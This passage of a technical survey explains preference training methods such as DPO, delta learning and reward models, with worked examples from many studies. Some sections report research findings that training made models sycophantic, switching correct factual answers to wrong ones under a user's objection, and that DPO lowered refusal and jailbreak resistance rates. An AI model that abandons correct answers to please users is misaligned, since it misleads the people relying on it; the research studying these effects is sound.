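Preference training can make a model better than the sources of its training answers, even when SFT on the same answers makes it worse. It moves the model in the direction from the rejected answers to the chosen ones, and the model can continue past the chosen ones. This is more than imitation, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned what anyone prefers, because the chosen and rejected answers may differ in ways nobody meant to teach. Experiments in which a reward model judges new answers give better evidence of preference learning, although researchers disagree about why this helps.

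### Better results from worse answers

The idea has a precedent in robotics. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues took flawed demonstrations ranked from worst to best, trained a reward function on the ranking, and used reinforcement learning to look for behavior that would earn a higher reward than the demonstrations. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the learned behavior often outperformed the best demonstration.

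*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that a pair of answers can improve a language model if one is better than the other in some informative way, even if the model could already write a better answer than either.

They first tested this on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored answers from many models. They removed all answers from models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They then trained two Llama 3 models on what was left, either with DPO on the pairs or with SFT on the chosen answers alone. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

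| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO improved the larger model by only 0.6 points, but SFT on the same chosen answers lowered its score by 7.8 points. SFT made the model write more like the weaker models, as its loss is designed to do. GPT-4 had judged these pairs, so its judgments could account for DPO's advantage, but most of Geng and colleagues' other experiments used no judge.

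### Three headings over two

To test the hypothesis on something they could count, Geng and colleagues treated bold section headings as if more were always better. They had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on them. These are the average numbers of headings it wrote afterward on new prompts:

| Training | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Headings written afterward |
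|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

After training on pairs where three headings were preferred to two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels had the opposite effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the direction of the contrast caused the change.

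The labels came from counting headings, and no reader wants 81 of them. People who prefer three headings to two may do so because three suit the topic, but these pairs don't show when to stop adding headings. No pair contains an answer with 20 headings, so how the model treats such an answer depends on how the network generalizes, and here it generalized to favor more headings.

SFT on answers with nine headings also overshot, producing 24.6 headings, so training can exceed its examples even without a contrast. The reversed labels are therefore better evidence for delta learning than the size of the overshoot.

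### How a contrast can point past both answers

Two weak sources can help a stronger model because DPO's best policy on source-labeled pairs multiplies the reference model's probabilities by (p/q)^(1/β) and rescales them. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The reference model gives the right one 70 percent of the time, the source of the chosen answers (p) 60 percent, and the source of the rejected answers (q) 40 percent. SFT on the chosen answers would pull the model down to 60 percent. DPO with β at 1 would multiply the model's original odds of being right by 2.25, the ratio between the two sources' odds, and so raise its accuracy to 84 percent.

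The formula contains no term for correctness, so the same training can also make a model less accurate. On a question where the chosen source is right 40 percent of the time and the rejected source is right 60 percent of the time, it lowers the model's accuracy from 70 to 51 percent. Delta learning works if the chosen source is better on most of what matters.

Geng and colleagues also used a model's own answers as the chosen ones, whereas SPIN uses them as the rejected ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected answers. SFT on its own answers lowered the 8B model's average across the eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO on these pairs raised it to 64.3. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO was small, but the model improved on seven of the eight benchmarks even though no chosen answer was better than what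 it could already write.

Developers can also exaggerate a contrast while generating data. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) generates answers by comparing a small model before and after alignment and favoring the tokens that alignment made more probable. A larger model then trains on these answers with SFT, followed by DPO. The full method produced an average gain of about 16.5 percent over the starting models. The larger model only imitates during the SFT stage, but the answers it imitates take the changes from alignment further than the small model's own training did.

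### Matching a more expensive recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data in Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training Llama models. Its developers had collected answers from large models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but labeled answers as chosen or rejected solely by the size of the model that wrote them. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one.

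The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The 0.4-point difference is too small to favor either, especially since both teams picked the best of several training runs.

This result alone doesn't show that the student surpassed its sources, because Qwen 2.5 3B was already better at some tasks. On MATH, it scored 63.1 and the student 31.2. A more revealing case is the student trained on answers from the 1.5B and 0.5B models, which were weaker on most tasks:

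| Benchmark | 0.5B model (rejected) | 1.5B model (chosen) | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 39.2 | 66.2 | 76.0 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 3.3 | 7.2 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 32.2 | 45.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.2 | 59.7 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 45.4 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 52.1 |
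| MATH (competition problems) | 27.2 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 60.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

In the first five rows, the student started ahead of both models and still improved. Copying either model's ability can't explain those gains, though it might explain part of the gain on MATH. The student got worse at coding.

Model size was a fairly good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5 percent of the size-based labels on the answers from the 3B and 1.5B models, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Size is less reliable for reasoning tasks than for search tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The larger model wrote the correct answer in 84.5 to 89.1 percent of the search pairs, but in only about 66 percent of the reasoning pairs.

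Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the method to models that reason at length. They paired answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with answers from a 3-billion-parameter one, without checking which were correct. DPO on these pairs improved a stronger model's mathematics about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1 answers that they had checked for correctness. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's answers made the stronger model worse.

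### A proof for a simpler learner

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler learner that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction θ, and it labels a point according to which side of the plane perpendicular to θ the point is on. One direction, θ*, labels every point correctly. When the points are scattered randomly, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*. The cosine of that angle is α, so a perfect model has α = 1.

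Two teachers, c and r, label each point, and c is more accurate. The student trains to prefer c's label with the loss

−[log P(label from c) − log P(label from r)]

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, the student moves toward c's label. Averaged over all points, its steps go in the direction

θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|

The part of this direction that points toward θ* has length α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever c is more accurate, however bad both teachers are. The rest points sideways and comes from the teachers' mistakes. Training improves the student at first if

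(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the step's sideways part and the student's)

where α₀ is the student's own cosine. In a space with many dimensions, two random sideways directions hardly overlap, so the condition usually holds. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 percent of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

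But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In this example, if the three models' errors are unrelated, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80 to about 80.2 percent. Training indefinitely would turn the student toward the difference between the teachers, which is right only 57 percent of the time, less often than either teacher. The theorem therefore limits how long training lasts.

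Real gains may be larger because two models from the same family probably share many mistakes, and shared mistakes cancel in the difference. But the difference still includes consistent habits of length, format and tone, which can add up over many examples.

### Do the chosen answers need to be good?

Delta learning seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters most in DPO. To separate quality from contrast, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate samples of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

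The student's performance improved as the average gap in ratings between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, then leveled off. Better chosen answers also helped, but most of the benefit came before they reached the quality of a model about as good as the student. With SFT, only answers from stronger models helped. DPO on chosen answers from the 3B model produced a larger gain than SFT on answers from the 72B model, although the student had already had SFT on strong answers.

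Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues relied heavily on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers. In Geng and colleagues' results, AlpacaEval 2 was also the benchmark most sensitive to the choice of models. When they replaced the 1.5B and 0.5B models with the 3B and 1.5B ones, its score rose from 15.8 to 36.1, while the average of the other ten benchmarks rose only from 63.6 to 66.1. The tone and detail of the chosen answers may matter a lot to a judge but little on a mathematics test.

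A gap in quality isn't always enough either. Preferring the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behavior, since even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that answers from 7B and 3B search models lowered a stronger model's score on MuSiQue, a test of multistep questions, by 1.3 points.

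### What else is in the contrast?

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how strong a clue to the label a difference in style between the two sources provides. If one source uses some feature with frequency a and the other with frequency b, a classifier that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

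½ + ½ |a − b|

If a clue appears in 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones, a model can tell them apart with 80 percent accuracy while ignoring their content. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken the clue. On mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting separated the chosen from the rejected answers perfectly for one pair of models and scored 0.83 for another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

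Curci and colleagues then compared size-labeled pairs with a dataset of many models' answers ranked by a judge. The judged data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, whereas the size-labeled pairs lowered it by an average of 0.14. Models trained on the size-labeled pairs became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers, but this didn't carry over to the benchmarks.

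This result conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success in replacing Tülu 3's data, and with a similar success on a larger OLMo 2 model. Answer length may partly explain the conflict. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, while in Curci and colleagues' main dataset they were longer in 82 percent of pairs. But some of Curci and colleagues' other model pairs lacked this length difference and also did poorly. Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the results for three of the four students tested, but the results remained well below those with judged data.

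In one experiment, it seemed to matter little whether the preferred solution was the right one. Lee and colleagues took right and wrong solutions from a single model and built four kinds of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. Each kind raised the student's mathematics average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. But wrong solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so preferring them to right ones should still have hurt. Some of the gain may come simply from training on this kind of text, and training on pairs with random labels would help to test that.

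Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example involving a value in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Olmo 3's developers adopted delta learning to get a useful signal from answers that no longer helped as SFT data (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Half of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs came from delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones.

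Blank and colleagues had models answer factual questions correctly, then had a simulated user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. The rate was 35 percent with only the delta learning pairs and 0.6 percent with the same pairs but reversed labels.

The pairs contain no obvious examples of a model giving in to objections. Only 4 percent of the conversations in the full dataset have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. But Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. This is roughly what the formula for DPO's optimum predicts, because log(p/q)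 takes the place of the reward.

SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so imitation alone would have passed on less of this flaw. Training on only the judged half of the data also had less than half of the full dataset's effect. Everyone involved presumably wanted a more capable model, and nobody had preferred one that abandons correct answers. But in these pairs, "better" meant more like the large model and less like the small one in every respect, including those no one had checked.

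Geng and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in safety tests. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted one set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) 49.0 percent of the time, while the 1.5B model resisted 77.7 percent of the time. After the student was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers, its resistance fell from 87.7 to 62.3 percent. Training on Tülu 3's judged data instead also lowered it, to 68.7 percent, so the training prompts may explain much of the drop.

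### Can a reward model add anything to the pairs?

Delta learning trains the policy directly on fixed pairs, while RLHF first fits a reward model to the pairs and then uses it to score new answers from the policy. Swamy and colleagues point out that it is unclear why the extra step should help, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and the new answers come with no new human judgments.

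They prove that under certain conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Suppose that every possible reward model corresponds to a policy, with

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

and that every policy corresponds to a reward model in the same way. The two classes are then equally expressive. Fitting the reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood selects the same π as fitting the policy to them directly. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under that reward. With a bonus for varied answers and no reference model, the best policy is proportional to exp(r), and exp(log π) is just π. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that direct fitting would have found.

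The argument also works with a reference model if the reward is log(π/π₀). It then gives the same policy as DPO with β = 1, provided the network can represent that policy. This holds for any number of pairs, whichever answers they cover. This kind of reward model is also undetermined wherever the pairs leave DPO's policy undetermined.

The experiments gave a different result. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In the offline version, they ran DPO on human-judged pairs. In the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same settings.

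With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the advantage stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same judgments. The chosen answers were also new, so the model had no fixed demonstrations to copy, unlike in the form of online DPO that nearly reduces to SFT.

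Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before proposing their own:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| New answers are informative in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model that learned only from the original pairs |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Both versions used the same form of penalty |
| Extra answers make the optimization easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results |
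| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Online DPO still helped when all the pairs came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar kinds of answers, which this does not explain |

They don't regard these factors as irrelevant, only as insufficient to explain the whole gap.

### Is judging easier than producing?

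Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

If neural networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model may learn to judge summaries well from data that are not enough to learn how to write them. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty because it is a sum of scores for individual tokens, and each score has to reflect how the rest of the answer might turn out.

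This is compatible with the equivalence theorems, which compare the best solutions and not the amount of data needed to find them. It implies that the advantage of online training should disappear with unlimited data, or when judging a response is no easier than producing one.

Swamy and colleagues tested the latter prediction in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which makes them much easier to produce, and online DPO improved the win rate by only about 1 point. They then scored ordinary summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it could write it down. Online DPO brought no improvement. In the ordinary task, reward models much smaller than the policy also selected summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

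Other explanations are possible. Swamy and colleagues sampled with little randomness, so many of the 25 two-word summaries were probably identical or nearly so, and training on the best and worst would then have taught the model little. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict overlap with a reference summary that wasn't in its input, and unreliable scores wouldn't help under any theory.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also finds that implicit reward models tend to generalize worse than ordinary ones, even with the same data, loss and underlying network. But it challenges the explanation that this is because they have to both score and generate answers. Implicit reward models often do worse when the wording of answers changes, which suggests that they depend too much on particular tokens.

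*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF does better than DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy is too limited to represent the best behavior. DPO does better when the policy is flexible enough but the reward model is not. In experiments on safety data, RLHF did worse than DPO when the researchers froze most of the reward model's layers. The paper also proves that in some cases learning a reward takes fewer examples than DPO, which supports Swamy and colleagues' central claim.

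Whether preference training can carry a model past its examples may depend on the value being taught. In the immigration example, a reader can probably recognize an answer that meets the strongest objection more easily than write one, so a reward model might learn that standard from a modest number of judgments. If a standard depends on the topic, the reader and the likely consequences, judging whether an answer satisfies it could be as hard as writing one that does, and a reward model would then have less of an advantage.

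## Do preference-trained models rank answers the way their training data does?

Preference-trained models often don't rank answers the way their training data does, if ranking means giving the preferred answer the higher probability. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, but often not enough to reverse the order when the rejected answer started out more likely. It can also make both answers less likely and raise the probability of another answer that nobody preferred. A model trained on pairs can therefore fail both to reproduce the chosen answers and to rank answers as the judges did.

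### Ranking accuracy

A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Suppose judges prefer a two-sided answer on immigration to a one-sided answer. If the model gives the two-sided answer a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and the one-sided answer a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵, it ranks the pair wrongly, although it will practically never write either.

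Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured this for several open models. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who proposed SPIN.) Most preference-trained models scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets. These are the results on one of them, AlpacaFarm, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Median ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Median ideal, adjusted for length |
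|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted scores fall below chance partly because judges tend to choose longer answers, and every extra token lowers a text's probability. Dividing the log-probability by length removes this penalty for length, but nobody knows how to sample from a model according to the adjusted scores, so they are less useful for predicting what it will write.

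The ideal columns show what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefer the chosen answer, the best policy for both RLHF and DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of that answer over the rejected one by [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

Chen and colleagues calculated the resulting accuracy for a range of β and found gaps of 19 to 59 points between the real models and the median ideal. The ideal is probably somewhat too high, because they treated a preference as nearly certain when raters were unanimous, and a small panel can agree on a question that would divide a larger one.

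The reference models also ranked answers poorly on most datasets. Further SFT on the chosen answers barely helped, which is expected because the SFT loss never compares two answers.

### How the loss can fall while the order stays wrong

Chen and colleagues examined what DPO does to answer pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and followed individual training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, where developers would normally stop training, fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that had started in the wrong order had switched to the right one. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

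The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair explains this:

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Here m is the gap between the two scores, and each score is β times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, which shrinks as m grows, whether or not the order of the two answers has changed.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and β is 0.1:

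| | Before training | Partway | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −120 | −123 | −126 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −100 | −113 | −126 |
| Score gap m | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Weight σ(−m) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

In the middle column, the loss has fallen by more than half and the chosen answer has the higher score. But the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times as probable.

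Chen and colleagues prove that the model ranks the preferred answer higher exactly when the loss on the pair is at or below −log σ(βc), where c is how much more log-probability the reference model gives the rejected answer than the preferred one. In the example c is 20, but 47 would not be unusual, since Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of about that size in a dataset based on UltraFeedback. The loss would then have to fall to 0.009. By that point the pair's weight would also be about 0.009, so training on the pair would barely change the model.

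Even DPO's optimal solution can rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen answer's. If 70 percent of judges prefer the chosen answer, the optimum at β = 0.1 narrows that gap by only 8.5, so the model still ranks the rejected answer higher.

Ranking two answers in the wrong order may have little effect on what the model writes when the answers are long texts, but it decides the answer to a multiple-choice question. If the two answers in the table were the only options, the partly trained model would still give the rejected one more than 99.99 percent of the time. A strong enough unwanted habit can therefore survive DPO while the training loss looks good. This may partly explain why, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO preserved more of a model's earlier political leaning than a second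 round of SFT did.

The loss does improve contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use this term in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The middle column of the table is a success by this measure. Standard results on the logistic loss show that a low enough loss guarantees high contextual accuracy. For example, if the loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible value, the accuracy is within 10 percentage points of its maximum. Wills and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee better generated answers, because both answers in a pair may still lose probability.

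### Likelihood displacement

In the example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −120 to −123 during training, making the answer about 20 times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For instance, little harm results when a chosen refusal loses probability to a differently worded refusal.

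Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues removed all three complications by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The chosen token still lost probability in every run:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Tokens that gained included |
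|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes |

Training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could therefore make it say "Yes." In the last row, the displacement was harmless because only the spelling changed.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each token in its vocabulary as another list. It computes a token's raw score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which is called an inner product. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and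 the remainder can point away from both.

In a simplified example, two numbers describe each token. The first measures disagreement and the second measures how common the word is. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the raw score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +4. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never," as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the tokens' own numbers, which helps "No" directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

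For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity between the chosen and rejected answers, called the CHES score. They add up the model's hidden states over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen answers consistently lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits separating the two answers barely predicted these changes.

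### Fewer refusals from training to refuse

Displacement did its most striking damage when Razin and colleagues tried to make two models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the winner. The models then trained on their own judged answers with DPO, and their refusal rates on the training prompts fell:

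| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both answers were refusals. Making one refusal less likely apparently made refusing in general less likely, much as making "Never" less likely had also made "No" less likely. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers caused a similar drop.

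Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the chosen answer's probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Training on a dataset of human-labeled answers from many different models caused no displacement. The failure therefore came from pairs whose two answers were too similar, and Razin and colleagues don't suggest it is universal. Developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where displacement may often be harmless.

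Displacement is also a separate problem from a wrong ranking. In these experiments, the chosen answer often remained more probable than the rejected one even as both became less probable.

### Learning dynamics and the squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how one training step on one answer changes the probability of every other answer. For a small step they split the change into three factors:

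change in log π ≈ −(learning rate) · A · K · G

G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training answer, with its sign reversed for rejected answers. K measures how similarly the model treats the training text and the observed text, and A accounts for the constraint that probabilities must sum to 1.

In SFT, G raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, and K spreads part of this effect to similar texts, so rephrasings of the demonstration also become more probable at first. Later G's effect weakens, and the rephrasings become less probable as the demonstration takes up more of the probability.

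DPO also pushes down the probability of the rejected answer, which has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call squeezing. Suppose that at some point in an answer four tokens have probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent, and training pushes down the last one. The raw score of each other token rises in proportion to its probability, so the most likely token gains most. After one large step, the probabilities are about 89, 8.7, 2.1 and 0.2 percent. The rejected token lost less than 1 percentage point, so most of the top token's roughly 9-point gain came from the two tokens in between. If training instead pushes down the 80 percent token by a step of the same size, it falls to 74 percent and all the others rise.

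When the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the upward push on one cancels this side effect of the downward push on the other. But two long answers soon diverge, after which each push acts in a different context. This explanation complements the one by Razin and colleagues, whose one-token experiments show displacement even when the pushes share a context.

Ren and Sutherland tracked where probability moved during DPO in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The chosen answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences all became less probable. But the average log-probability of the sequence made up of the model's most probable token at each position rose from −113 to −63. They suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. The same shift would also strengthen whatever biases the model started with.

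However, rephrasings of the chosen answers declined more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, so the model had learned something about the difference between the two beyond their exact wording.

Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable, which is common when another model or a person wrote it. This is a reason to prefer pairs sampled from the model itself, but the refusal experiment shows that sampling alone isn't enough when the two answers are too alike. To make the rejected answers less improbable, Ren and Sutherland tried running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47 percent of comparisons with an ordinarily trained model before DPO and 69 percent after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, its win rate rose from 47 to 60 percent.

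Later work mostly confirms the effect and tries to reduce the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that process images as well as text, and traces it to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart. DPO's shrinking weight often doesn't suppress the push from such answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and reduces it with an optimizer that penalizes this curvature. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) weakens the push on the rejected answer. It also cites an argument that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answer less likely, but the groups of pairs with low CHES scores are a counterexample.

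This problem can also occur in reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, where penalizing wrong answers can interfere with learning the right ones. The proposed fix spares the tokens in a wrong answer where a penalty would do the most harm, and it improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

### When no policy fits the preferences

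Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited clean data and perfect optimization. The derivation of DPO assumes a policy that can set the probability of every answer independently. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. DPO therefore finds the closest fit the network can represent, and which fit is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

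They construct an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't raise the first answer without lowering the second. The reference model gives each a third. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Judges prefer the first, DPO raises θ to match, and the second answer, the best of the three, pays for it. Gopalan and colleagues prove the result for large β, but it also holds at β = 1:

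| | First answer (reward 2) | Second answer (reward 3) | Third answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

RLHF does better because it fits the reward separately and then finds the available policy that scores highest on it. This works only if the reward model scores the second answer correctly, which requires at least some comparisons that include that answer. The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss to account for what the policy can't represent. It consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. However, a network with billions of parameters is much less constrained than the example, and nobody has shown how often outright reversals happen in practice.

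Wills and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the policy is flexible enough but no set of scores fits the judges' preferences. This can happen even when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70 percent of the time. The order is consistent, but in the Bradley-Terry model the first two figures imply that A beats C 84 percent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO's best fit is 64, 64 and 76 percent, which preserves the order but misstates how strong each preference is.

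They measure this misfit by taking three answers and adding the log-odds that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The sum is zero for every set of three answers if and only if a single scale fits the preferences. A larger network can reduce other errors but not this misfit.

### Does DPO's implicit reward generalize?

Ranking accuracy is based on the probabilities a model gives to answers. Answers can also be ranked by the model's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), which adjusts for how probable each answer already was under the reference model. In the worked pair, the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward from the first successful step. Ranking answers outside the training data correctly is a harder test.

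*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward model with separate reward models trained on the same pairs, using models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Neither had an advantage on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90 percent of comparisons. The implicit reward model was 3 percent less accurate on average and 7 percent less accurate at most.

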